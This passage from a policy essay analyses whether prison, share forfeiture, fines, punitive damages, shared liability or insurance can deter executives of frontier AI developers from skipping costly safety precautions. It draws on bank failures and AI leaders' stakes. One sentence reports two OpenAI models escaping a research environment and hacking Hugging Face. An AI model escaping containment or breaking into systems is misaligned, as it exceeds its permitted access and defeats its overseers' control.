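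Segerson and Tietenberg pointed to the Clean Water Act, an American law that already worked this way. It allowed up to a year in prison for a first negligent violation, along with fines of up to $25,000 a day.

### Firms as monitors

Before the state can punish employees, it has to find out what they did, and companies often know more than investigators. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) examined how the law can get companies to use what they know. They noted that a company can punish staff itself, make misconduct harder or less rewarding, and monitor, investigate and report. Strict liability encourages companies to punish and prevent misconduct, but can discourage them from monitoring and reporting.

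Suppose a company's employees commit ten offences a year, each doing $1m of harm. Regulators discover 20% of them and fine the company $5m for each discovery, so it pays an average of $10m a year. A monitoring programme would cut the offences to four, but its records would lead regulators to 80% of those, and the average fines would rise to $16m a year. The programme would prevent $6m of harm a year but add $6m to the company's fines, so the company has a good reason not to start it.

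Arlen and Kraakman propose setting a high penalty and reducing it for companies that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced fine, $1.25m in this example, should still equal the harm divided by the new chance of detection. The company would then pay $4m a year with the programme, instead of $10m without it. A company that does everything required of it still pays for the harm, so it does not take on too much dangerous business.

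Since 1991, American federal sentencing guidelines had reduced fines for companies with compliance programmes. Arlen and Kraakman thought that the guidelines did not give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. They also doubted that one formula could suit every corporate crime.

This problem is much greater for the false test results and ignored warnings that might come before a $10tn disaster than for the disaster itself, which regulators would notice without the company's help. Most of a compliance programme's value comes from finding these early, but doing so creates evidence against the company and its executives.

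A company's threat to investigate and dismiss offenders may also be hard to believe, because carrying it out is expensive once the offence is over. Employees who expect the company to do nothing will ignore the threat. A legal duty to investigate, with a penalty for neglecting it, makes the threat believable.

Arlen and Kraakman also noted that managers of public companies bear much of the burden of monitoring but do not directly pay the company's fines. They cited evidence that public companies were more likely to commit crimes when managers owned a smaller share of them. This suggests that much ordinary corporate crime harms shareholders, who would like managers to prevent it. They thought prison could only partly make up for employees' lack of money, because it is expensive and long terms need to be kept for the worst offences. They left penalties aimed at supervisors to a later paper.

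Very severe penalties on the company could also backfire. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, Hamdani and Klement argued that a penalty harsh enough to end a professional firm might discourage its members from monitoring one another.

### When the firm cannot pay

In all these arguments, the company wants its staff to be careful but has trouble getting them to be. But a company that cannot pay for the harm its staff could cause may not want them to be careful.

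Suppose the company in Polinsky and Shavell's example has only $50,000. If an employee takes care, the chance of losing that money falls by 3 percentage points, which is worth $1,500 to the company. But the company would have to pay him $2,000 for his effort, so it would not want him to take care even if it could watch him all day. It would prefer care only if it had at least $66,667 to lose.

Punishing the employee can now give the company a reason to prefer a careful one. If he risks a $10,000 fine and eight months in prison for carelessness, a penalty equivalent to $26,000, he will demand about $1,040 more in salary to accept a 4% chance of it. A careful employee therefore saves the company about $2,540, which is more than the $2,000 that care costs. The company pays the extra salary before any accident, while it still has money, whereas it owes damages only afterward, when it may have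 nothing left. Punishing the employee can therefore partly replace the deterrence lost when the company cannot pay full damages.

An insolvent firm also loses the means to discipline its employees. After a disaster that destroys the company, careful and careless employees alike lose their jobs. The company cannot cut next year's bonus or refuse a promotion, and the owners, who have already lost their whole investment, gain nothing by suing a former manager. Only the state can then punish careless employees without also punishing careful ones.

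This is a stronger case for punishing individuals than either 1990s article made, since both assumed in their main models that the company could pay. Segerson and Tietenberg did mention companies that put hazards into subsidiaries with little money, and suggested fining only substandard conduct as a partial remedy. Arlen and Kraakman likewise thought that penalties for breaching a duty might work better than strict liability when a company could become insolvent.

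### Buying off the risk of prison

How much of the cost comes back to the firm through salaries depends on the size of the harm. The example firm gains $6bn by skipping its precaution, which costs $10bn and would save it only $4bn. Suppose the law imprisons its chief executive for ten years if he skips the precaution and a disaster happens. At $50m a year, that term is as bad for him as losing $500m, and a 1.0% chance of it is as bad as losing $5m. The firm could pay him an extra $5m to take the risk and still be almost $6bn better off.

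To make the firm itself prefer the precaution, the extra pay would have to reach $6bn. That would require prison terms equivalent to $600bn in total, or 12,000 years at the chief executive's rate, which is ten years each for 1,200 executives. Prison can make a small company with little money careful by raising the salaries it has to pay, but it cannot do this for a company whose possible harm is 20 times its assets.

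The threat must therefore work by making the executive buy a precaution that the owners would rather skip. That is possible in a company whose scattered shareholders leave such decisions to him. But determined owners can replace him with someone who will accept the risk for more money. An explicit bonus for ignoring a danger would be evidence against the board, but a generous salary that depends on profits has much the same effect. A court could hardly tell which part of that salary pays for the risk of prison.

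Arlen and Kraakman expected companies to compensate employees for penalties for accidental harm but not for deliberate wrongs, since the company does not want a deliberate wrong and the employee can avoid it. Their reasoning about deliberate wrongs assumes that the company pays the full cost of the harm. A company that would pay only 5% of that cost may want the wrong committed, and so have a reason to pay its employees to take the risk.

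The same assumption matters for promises to repay an employee's fine. Polinsky and Shavell thought the law should allow employees to insure themselves, or companies to repay them, provided that the company's liability and the employee's together equal the harm. The company and employee would then have the right incentive to weigh the employee's peace of mind against the loss of care. At the example firm, their combined liability would fall about $9.5tn short of the harm, so this justification fails and there is a good case for banning such promises. The prison term needs no such ban, since the company cannot serve it.

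The company can, however, choose who is likely to serve it. If the law punishes whoever signed the safety approval, a cheaper person can sign. Suppose a division head would pay $2m to avoid each year in prison and a safety engineer $200,000:

| Person who signs | Money equivalent of ten years in prison | Extra pay for a 1.0% chance of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | $500m | $5m |
| Division head | $20m | $200,000 |
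| Safety engineer | $2m | $20,000 |

Having an engineer sign instead of the chief executive lowers the cost of the threat by up to 99.6% and leaves the chief executive free to refuse the money for the precaution. The engineer may also know less about the penalty than the company's lawyers do. If he understands it, he can refuse to sign, which would be a useful warning, but the company may then look for a less worried engineer. Punishment could also fall on subordinates without any planning, as at Bhopal, where the local managers sentenced to prison said the parent company had designed the plant.

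### Whom the law should expose

Whom the law should threaten depends on which decision went wrong. An operator who ignores an alarm makes that choice himself, and threatening the chief executive would influence him only indirectly. But no engineer can buy a $10bn precaution, however much he fears prison, so the law has to threaten whoever controls the budget.

Large accidents often involve both kinds of decision. Segerson and Tietenberg's result for cases where pay reflects neither party's choices supports penalizing both. Adding prison is unlikely to make the total punishment excessive when the combined penalties are so far below the harm. But imprisoning people who had no real choice adds to the cost of punishment without preventing any harm.

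Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American law can hold a senior officer criminally liable for a violation he could have prevented. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases under federal food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the defendant ran a company that shipped mislabelled drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), he was the president of a supermarket chain with rats in a warehouse. The court upheld both convictions for what employees had done. As Slabe (2026) summarises the rule in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, the officer need not have committed the violation or known about it, but he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

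The rule makes it hard to shift blame to a subordinate. An engineer who signs a form does not gain power over the budget, so he has a defence if he asked for the money and an executive refused. The executive has no such defence. The rule also gives the engineer a reason to make his request in writing.

Because the responsible-officer rule does not require knowledge, an executive gains less by avoiding bad news. If the law punished only those who knew of a danger, a careful lawyer might advise him not to commission a study of it. Under the responsible-officer rule, he can be guilty even if he never commissions the study, and the study might help him prevent the violation.

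The rule's weakness is its narrow defence. An executive who took every reasonable precaution may still have had the power to do more, so a court could convict him without finding him at fault. This brings back the waste that Polinsky and Shavell wanted to avoid by imprisoning only careless employees. That waste may matter little when the penalty is small. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and that it presumes prosecutors must prove fault when penalties are severe. The doctrine is therefore a poor basis for sentences of ten or twenty years.

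Slabe, who worked on Australian workplace law as a policy adviser, reports that it exposes company officers to up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a worker's death. The offence he proposes for AI companies would apply to the company but not its officers, and a company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. If a company might do far more harm than it could pay for, the threat of conviction after a catastrophe would add little to the threat of bankruptcy.

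A fault rule for senior people could keep the useful part of the American doctrine by making liability depend on whether an executive took reasonable steps to find out about the danger and prevent it. Ignorance would be no excuse for an executive who should have asked. The standard would still be uncertain for rare disasters, as the Tokyo Electric cases showed, so regulators would have to define part of it in advance.

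Courts may also struggle to identify the person responsible when many people share a decision. A chief executive can say that the board set the budget, and directors can say that they relied on him. The law could require the company to name, before starting a dangerous project, the senior person responsible for its safety. That would make prosecution easier, but it could recreate the problem of the hired signatory. At the example firm, naming someone would help only if he had the authority to spend the $10bn, or to stop the project if the board refused.

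## Whether prison can outweigh an executive's gains, from the 2008 banks to AI founders

An executive with the authority to buy the example firm's precaution may still be richer if he skips it. The firm gains $6bn by skipping it, so an executive who owns 5% of the shares gains $300m. The threat of prison has to outweigh that gain.

Shares encourage this kind of risk because their value can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. Suppose the example firm can choose between a safe project that adds $20bn to its value and a gamble that is equally likely to add $600bn or cause $1tn of harm. The gamble costs society $200bn on average. Shareholders can lose only the firm's $500bn, so they gain $50bn on average and prefer the gamble. An executive with 5% of the shares would gain $2.5bn on average from the gamble and $1bn from the safe project.

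Stock options strengthen the preference. If the executive had options to buy 5% of the firm at today's price, he would gain $15bn on average from the gamble, because he would share in the $600bn and lose nothing in the disaster. Some awards pay out only for a spectacular success. Elon Musk will receive another billion shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, if SpaceX establishes a colony of a million people on Mars, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*.

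### What the heads of two failed banks took out

The American investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Each bank's chief executive lost nearly all the value of shares that had been worth more than $900m at their peak. Several commentators concluded from these losses that pay could not have encouraged the banks' risk-taking. One was Joseph Grundfest, the critic of unlimited shareholder liability, who wrote that "incentives cannot be blamed for the credit crisis".

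In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) measured, in January 2009 dollars, how much five top executives at each bank had taken out before the collapse.

| Five top executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327m | $164m |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | $1,106m | $850m |
| Total taken out | about $1.4bn | about $1bn |
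| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800m | about $600m |

Both groups of executives ended the period with large net gains, while shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither bank took back any bonuses, although the record profits that had justified them largely vanished. Executives had to wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay, but older awards kept becoming available for sale, and both groups took out money every year.

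The sales do not show that anyone saw the collapse coming. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, kept about twice as many shares as he sold. Bebchuk and his colleagues accept that the executives may have misjudged the risks and would have made much more if the banks had survived. They conclude only that bad incentives remain a possible cause, because the executives could profit from short-term results even if pursuing them raised the chance of a large loss later.

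If the executives misjudged the risks, the threat of prison for causing a collapse would probably have had little effect on them, because they would not have expected a collapse.

### Britain's offence of causing a bank to fail

After the crisis, a British parliamentary commission proposed making reckless bank management a criminal offence and deferring bankers' pay. The journalist Lukas Becker reported both proposals in *Bank supervision gets personal as UK focuses on accountability*. The offence became law in the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* and took effect in March 2016.

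The offence applies to senior managers of banks, building societies and some large investment firms. Prosecutors must prove that a manager took or agreed to a decision, or failed to prevent one, while aware that it might cause the institution to fail. They must also prove that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position, and that the decision caused the failure. The maximum sentence is seven years, according to Doyle's *The Reckless Senior Banker*.

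Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with the offence in the decade since. Lawyers had expected it to be hard to use. Cornerstone Barristers' *Reckless bankers to face possible prosecution* (2018) described the chance of a conviction as "somewhat remote" because of what the prosecution must prove, and the headline of City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called the offence an "unworkable paper tiger". It also applies only after an institution has failed, which rarely happens.

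Regulators have instead fined managers for breaching conduct rules, which they can do even if the bank has not failed. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank for such a breach, according to GTR's *Banks to face greater scrutiny as PRA fines ex-Wyelands chief*. Macfarlanes' *Second fine by PRA for breach of senior manager conduct rules* noted that this was only the authority's second such fine.

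The offence is probably a weak deterrent, although the lack of prosecutions does not prove that it deters nobody. Suppose a banker can earn an extra $100m from a strategy that raises the chance of failure by 10 percentage points, and would pay $5m to avoid each year in prison. The maximum seven-year sentence is as bad for him as losing $35m. If prosecutors convict one in five of those responsible for failures, the strategy adds two percentage points to his chance of prison, an expected loss equivalent to $700,000.

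### The sentence needed at the example firm

The same problem is much larger at the example firm. If prison follows only a disaster, and courts convict the executive half the time, skipping the precaution adds 0.4 percentage points to his chance of prison, half of the 0.8-point rise in the chance of disaster. To offset his $300m gain, a sentence would have to be as bad for him as losing $75bn. If skipping the precaution is itself a crime, and authorities catch and imprison him for it 30% of the time, a sentence as bad for him as losing $1bn is enough.

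The table also gives the figures for a hired manager with 0.1% of the shares. The prison terms in years are based on the earlier assumption that the executive would pay $50m to avoid each year.

| Executive's share of the firm | Gain from skipping the precaution | Sentence needed if prison follows only a disaster | Sentence needed if the omission is punished 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300m | $75bn (1,500 years) | $1bn (20 years) |
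| 0.1% | $6m | $1.5bn (30 years) | $20m (5 months) |

Imprisoning the executive only if he skipped the precaution would slightly reduce the sentence needed to deter him, because buying the precaution would then remove his whole risk of prison. For the 5% owner, the sentence would fall from the equivalent of $75bn to $60bn. But if the chance of conviction after a disaster were 5% instead of 50%, as the British experience suggests it might be, the $75bn would become $750bn.

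No legislature can impose a 1,500-year sentence, but 20 years is within the usual range. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

### What the leaders of AI companies own

The leaders of frontier AI developers differ greatly in how much of their companies they own.

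Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, owned about 1.3% of the company after its shares began trading in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Dario Amodei Net Worth*. Bloomberg valued the stake at $21.6bn. The same shares were worth $19.7bn at the offer price and $26.5bn when trading opened, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO jackpot!* (2026). Each of the seven founders also sold shares worth about $280m in the offering. Amodei has written that all seven pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though the pledges are "voluntary and revocable", according to Anthropic's filing.

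Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, disclosed in court in May 2026 that he held a stake worth almost $30bn (The Straits Times, *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*, 2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars). That is about 3.5% of OpenAI at the March valuation given in Financial Express' *$965bn valuation fuels $8bn net worth*. Elon Musk's 48.4% stake in SpaceX was worth nearly $907bn in August, though some of his shares depend on conditions he has yet to meet (Chowdhury, *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, 2026).

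Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, owns no shares in it and has a reported salary of about $76,000, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. In November 2026 he said he should have taken Brockman's advice and accepted shares.

The last two columns of the table apply each percentage to the invented example firm. They do not describe these companies or anything their leaders have done.

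| Leader | Reported stake | Gain from skipping the precaution, for a stake of that size | Penalty needed if the omission is punished 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (SpaceX, including xAI) | 48.4%, August 2026 | $2.9bn | $9.7bn |
| Brockman (OpenAI) | about 3.5%, May 2026 | $210m | $700m |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | 1.3%, November 2026 | $78m | $260m |
| Altman (OpenAI) | none, November 2026 | $0 | $0 |

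A leader who owns no shares in his company can still gain from what it does. Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, and some of them do business with OpenAI. He proposed that OpenAI invest about $500m in Helion, a fusion company in which he was a long-standing shareholder, at more than six times its previous valuation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). He took no part in the formal decision. A law that covered only an executive's shares in his own company would miss interests like these.

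### Whether the very rich fear prison more

The $50m a year is a guess, and a billionaire might pay far more. The calculation also assumes that an extra $300m matters as much to someone whose 5% stake in the example firm is worth $25bn as to anyone else. That is doubtful, since it would add only 1.2% to his fortune.

Suppose instead that he cares about percentage changes in his wealth, so that going from $10bn to $20bn pleases him as much as going from $20bn to $40bn. If he thought the prison sentence worse than losing 95% of his fortune, he would then turn down the $300m, even if he would be imprisoned only after a disaster. Losing that much would leave him with about $1.3bn, and many people would rather have $1.3bn and their freedom than spend the rest of their lives in prison. So the $75bn figure may greatly understate how well prison can deter a very rich founder.

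On the same assumption, a founder with nearly all his money in the firm would pay for the precaution without the threat of prison, because a disaster would wipe out his shares. Once he had more than about $3bn outside the firm, he would skip it, since he could lose the shares and still be very rich. Amodei sold about 1.4% of his shares in the offering, so nearly all his wealth is still in Anthropic. Nobody knows how well this assumption describes real billionaires, but it suggests that a founder becomes less careful as he sells his shares.

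Prison is also hard to insure against. A shareholder can guard against a fall in the share price by selling, or by buying a contract that pays out if it happens. An executive who risks prison can only ask the firm for more pay for taking that risk, and a founder who owns half the firm would bear half the cost of that pay.

### Longer sentences or likelier ones

Lengthening a sentence may deter less than the number of years suggests. In *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, Polinsky and Shavell (1999) pointed out that people care less about years that are far away. If someone discounts the future at 10% a year, doubling a sentence from five years to ten makes it only 62% worse for him. The 5% owner, who would pay $50m to avoid a year in prison, would then see 20 years as equivalent to losing about $470m and 30 years as equivalent to losing about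 $520m, both well short of the $1bn needed to deter him. Even with a 30-year sentence, the chance of punishment would have to rise from 30% to about 58%.

The first year in prison may also be much worse than later years. Polinsky and Shavell thought this likely for white-collar offenders, who lose their reputation and earning power however short their sentence. In one of their examples, the first year counts as 200 units of harm to the offender and each later year as 10. Making a ten-year sentence 20% longer then increases the threat by only 7%, while making it 20% more likely increases it by 20%.

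For such people, they found that a shorter sentence with a higher chance of punishment may be best. If an executive would pay $400m to avoid his first year in prison and $30m to avoid each later one, a one-year sentence imposed 75% of the time would deter him as well as a 20-year sentence imposed 31% of the time. People who broke the law anyway would serve nine months on average under the first policy and more than six years under the second. But the first policy needs more inspectors.

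Polinsky and Shavell found that when each year in prison is harder to bear than the last, the best policy is to impose the longest possible sentence, but rarely, because this saves on both policing and prisons. They also noted that people may misjudge how bad prison is. Few executives have been there, and if they imagine it as worse than it is, shorter sentences will be enough to deter them.

### Leaders who act from belief or rivalry

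All these calculations treat the executive as motivated by money. The economist Dean Baker makes the same assumption in *If the AI executives are driving drunk* (Resilience, 2026), arguing that AI leaders take risks for profit and should face financial losses and possibly prison.

Accounts of AI leaders' motives differ. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), based on more than two dozen interviews, emphasises Amodei's sense of responsibility and his belief that AI is advancing faster than most people appreciate. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he was doing the job because he loved it, and has since said that if OpenAI's share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk accuses its leaders of enriching themselves, while OpenAI says he wants control and is trying to help his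 own AI company. What leaders say about their own or their rivals' motives is weak evidence, but money is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Altman, who took no shares in OpenAI.

A leader who owns no shares may still need as large a penalty as an owner if he has other motives. If he would give up $300m of his own money to avoid the delay that the precaution causes, deterring him takes the same $1bn threat as deterring a 5% owner. Taking the company's shares would not affect him, but prison would, unless he thought winning was worth the risk of being locked up.

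An executive's confidence in the firm's safety is a more serious obstacle to deterrence. A 5% owner might sincerely believe that the risks are a tenth of their true size, so that the precaution cuts the chance of disaster only from 0.1% to 0.02%. He would then think that skipping it gains him $480m and adds 0.04 percentage points to his chance of prison after a disaster. To deter him, the sentence would have to be as bad for him as losing $1.2tn, up from $75bn if he judged the risks correctly. If inspectors punish skipping the precaution 30% of the time, the figure rises only from $1bn to $1.6bn, because his chance of being caught does not depend on how dangerous he thinks the system is.

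Some people who build AI systems think the systems might kill everyone, including their builders. If the example firm's disaster were of that kind, skipping the precaution would add 0.8 percentage points to the executive's own chance of dying. An executive who accepts that risk is unlikely to be deterred by a smaller chance of prison, and if the disaster happened, there would be no court to convict him.

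However, an AI founder may believe that a rival will cause the same disaster if he does not. He then thinks he can do little to reduce his chance of dying, but he can still avoid prison by obeying the rules. Punishing him for failing to obey them might therefore influence him even if the danger does not, because the punishment depends on what he does and comes before any disaster.

Baker sets extinction aside and writes about smaller disasters, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls or falsifies drug trial results. Prosecutors could deal with many of these, but a large company could usually pay for the harm, so the fines-first rule would rely mainly on fines. Prison after the event is most useful for larger harms that exceed the company's assets but leave the executives alive and the courts working.

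### Taking the shares first

By the same rule, a court should take an executive's shares before sending him to prison. When inspectors catch the omission 30% of the time, the 5% owner must face a loss of $1bn, or 4% of his $25bn stake, to be deterred. The percentage is the same for every owner because the gain from skipping the precaution is proportional to the stake, so a law could make any executive who skipped it forfeit 4% of his shares. For someone motivated by money, this would deter as well as the 20-year sentence in the table, and no court would have to estimate how much he would pay to stay out of prison.

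Making an executive forfeit his shares after a disaster would achieve little, because they would already be worthless. A court could instead claw back money he had made from earlier sales and bonuses, which could have recovered a great deal at Bear Stearns and Lehman. But even if the 5% owner had sold his whole stake for $25bn, a 0.4-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing it all would cost him only $100m on average. That is a third of what he gains by skipping the precaution.

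Deferral would stop executives from cashing out before the danger becomes clear. The five-year wait at the two banks did not stop them, because they could sell some shares every year. Bebchuk and his colleagues quote a stricter proposal from Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, that senior executives keep most of their shares at least until they retire. Deferral alone would still leave the 5% owner with his $300m gain, since shares he cannot sell also rise in value when the firm saves $10bn. It would help mainly if he fears losing most of his fortune.

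All three remedies have gaps. An executive can borrow against shares that he cannot sell, as Altman has done with his holdings in start-ups, so a deferral rule would have to cover loans too. Shares that founders give to charity are out of reach unless the law can recover gifts. A board is also unlikely to take shares from someone who controls it. Musk has 85% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Semafor, so at a company like that a regulator or court would have to take them.

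A leader who owns none of his company has no shares to forfeit, but he may have other wealth. Financial Express reported that Forbes put Sam Altman's wealth at $3.5bn, mostly from outside investments. A fine could take such wealth, though it might not deter a leader who cared more about the project than about money.

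## Whether frontier AI developers can pay for a catastrophe, 2023–2026

Whether the leading AI developers resemble the example firm depends on how much they could pay, and they have grown so fast that estimates soon go out of date. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thought a sudden $20bn liability could well bankrupt most AI start-ups, though Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than six times that amount in cash and short-term investments.

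### Valuation and cash

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because it had to publish accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The table compares them with the costs Friedman cites for two disasters, $125bn for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and $16tn for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States alone. Most of the figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The second row adds a $26bn private share sale and the $79.4bn that Anthropic expected to receive from its public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

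| Anthropic in 2026 | Amount | Share of Katrina's cost | Share of the pandemic's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.8bn | 105% | 0.8% |
| The same, plus the money raised in November | about $237bn | 190% | 1.5% |
| Market value at the offer price, existing shares | $1.1tn | 880% | 7% |
| Market value at the offer price, with staff options and awards | $1.5tn | 1,200% | 9% |

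Other developers have comparable valuations. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.77tn when it sold shares in June 2026. OpenAI was worth roughly $850bn in March 2026, nearly three times its value a year earlier. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions in mid-2025, when Trout examined them. Anthropic could pay for the damage from another Hurricane Katrina in cash, and each of those four could probably do so by borrowing or selling assets, but none of these companies could pay for another pandemic.

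A company's valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster could destroy those expectations within days. Customers might leave, and a government might order the company's models offline. Trout notes that most of a young AI company's assets are its staff, algorithms and brand, which creditors cannot easily sell. The staff can also leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements. In November 2023, within days of the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to move to Microsoft.

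Victims would also have to share whatever remained with the company's other creditors. Anthropic has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8bn due within a year. Suppose it did $500bn of harm, had only its $237bn left, and owed suppliers $300bn for broken contracts. If all creditors ranked equally, victims would receive about $148bn, or 30% of their losses.

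A large group such as Alphabet is a safer source of compensation, because it has physical data centres and businesses that do not depend on one model. But if a separate subsidiary develops the model, limited liability may protect the rest of the group.

### Why a valuation still matters for deterrence

If a catastrophe destroys a developer's market value, victims cannot collect that value, but shareholders still lose it. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares ended their first day of trading at just over $97. That price values the existing shares at about $1.3tn. If a disaster would wipe out that whole sum, cutting the disaster's probability by 0.8 percentage points is worth just over $10bn to shareholders, so a company of that value would barely be willing to buy the example firm's $10bn precaution.

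The largest developers therefore have more reason to be careful than their cash alone would give them. The incentive is still only about an eighth of the $80bn that the precaution is worth to society. It also shrinks if their shares fall, which could happen for reasons unrelated to safety.

Trout doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem. He points out that the standard model counts only a company's present assets and ignores its future profits and anything its leaders value besides money. He thinks Sam Altman or Elon Musk would not behave much differently if his company had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash to cover an accident. He gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and rivals' ability to copy safety research without paying for it. These are plausible causes of carelessness, but several developers could already pay the sums in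 his thought experiment, so it does not show how their leaders would behave if their companies had to bear a $10tn loss.

### What insurance covers

Insurance adds little to these sums. Trout found that even the largest buyers, such as airlines and nuclear operators, have at most about $20bn of cover in total, which is 0.2% of the example firm's possible harm. AI developers' ordinary policies probably cover most of the small accidents that have happened so far, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. But those policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payment for any single incident.

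### Fines under AI laws

Legislators have set fines for AI developers far below what the companies could pay.

| Law | Maximum fine | Harm or risk that the law addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Systemic risks from the most capable models |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | $1m per violation | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in one incident |
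| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | "Critical harm", including a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress | $20m a day | Events such as ten deaths, $100m of economic damage or loss of control over a model |

These fines mostly punish breaches of safety and reporting duties that may never lead to harm, so comparing them directly with the cost of a disaster would be misleading. A $1m fine is enough for a breach that adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1bn accident, if regulators always discover such breaches. The same fine is far too small for the example firm, which adds $80bn of expected harm by leaving out its precaution. For Anthropic, $1m is less than 0.001% of its cash.

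The European ceiling is much higher for a large company. If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue of $17bn every quarter for a year, its maximum fine would be about $2bn. For a group with $400bn of annual revenue, the maximum would be $12bn. The example firm is $6bn better off without its precaution, so a $12bn fine would change its decision if the rules required the precaution and regulators caught the omission more than half the time.

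Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the Kill Switch Act in July 2026, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut off a dangerous model. A daily fine has the advantage of growing while the violation continues. But Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged $184m a day, so a company of its size could pay $20m a day and still profit from defying an order that would stop most of its business. The government would have to rely on its power to enforce the shutdown rather than on the fine.

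By the fines-first rule, legislators should raise these ceilings before they turn to prison.

### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The company would pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe happened, while it still had money.

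Suppose the flaw that the example firm's precaution fixes also causes smaller accidents, each doing $100m of harm. The chance of one is 20% without the precaution and 4% with it. If punitive damages were $37.5bn per accident, the precaution would save the firm another $6bn on average, just enough to make it worth buying. The award would have to be $475bn, almost everything the firm owns, to charge it for all the expected harm that it could not pay for after a disaster.

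Even the smaller award is 375 times the harm. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, so Weil's proposal would probably need a different legal basis at this scale.

A court would also have to estimate how much worse an accident could have been. In July 2026, POLITICO reported that OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts could disagree widely about the chance that such a failure would have ended in a catastrophe, and punitive damages would rise or fall in proportion to that chance. A company that might owe billions for a small accident also has a strong reason to hide it.

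Weil's rule could replace prison for dangers that usually cause visible smaller accidents first, if the law also required companies to report those accidents. It would do nothing about a disaster that came without warning.

### Sending the bill to rivals

Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability would make the other developers pay whatever a bankrupt one could not. Each developer's share would rise with the computing power it used, the size of the models it trained and its earnings from AI. He based the idea on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

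Suppose four rivals could each pay $500bn towards the example firm's disaster. Its precaution would then save them $16bn on average. They could pay the firm the $6bn needed to persuade it to buy the precaution and still be $10bn better off. In practice, they would probably prefer to agree on common safety standards and outside audits, and Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law to allow this. He also expects rivals to share tools for controlling AI systems. They have little reason to do so now, because such tools are easy to copy and hard to profit from.

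A developer could be more careless if others share the bill. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only once the responsible company has nothing left, so it loses as much as it would if it paid alone. He would consider exceptions for a company whose failure would itself be dangerous, for example because a less careful competitor might buy its technology. These exceptions would weaken the company's incentive to be careful, although he suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that it must repay.

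The rivals' wealth may also disappear when victims need it. Google and Amazon each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100bn at the offer price, which they would lose in a disaster that bankrupted Anthropic. If governments responded by restricting all similar models, every developer's value would fall at the same time.

Shared liability would make prison unnecessary at the example firm only if its rivals had at least $750bn at stake between them, even after the disaster, and could both see whether the firm had taken the precaution and influence its decision. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts finding the first company liable. If courts seldom do, rivals face little risk of having to pay.

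### Compulsory insurance

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that the law should require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes. He favours at least $2bn of cover, with no exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. He would bar developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would have no independent reason to demand care.

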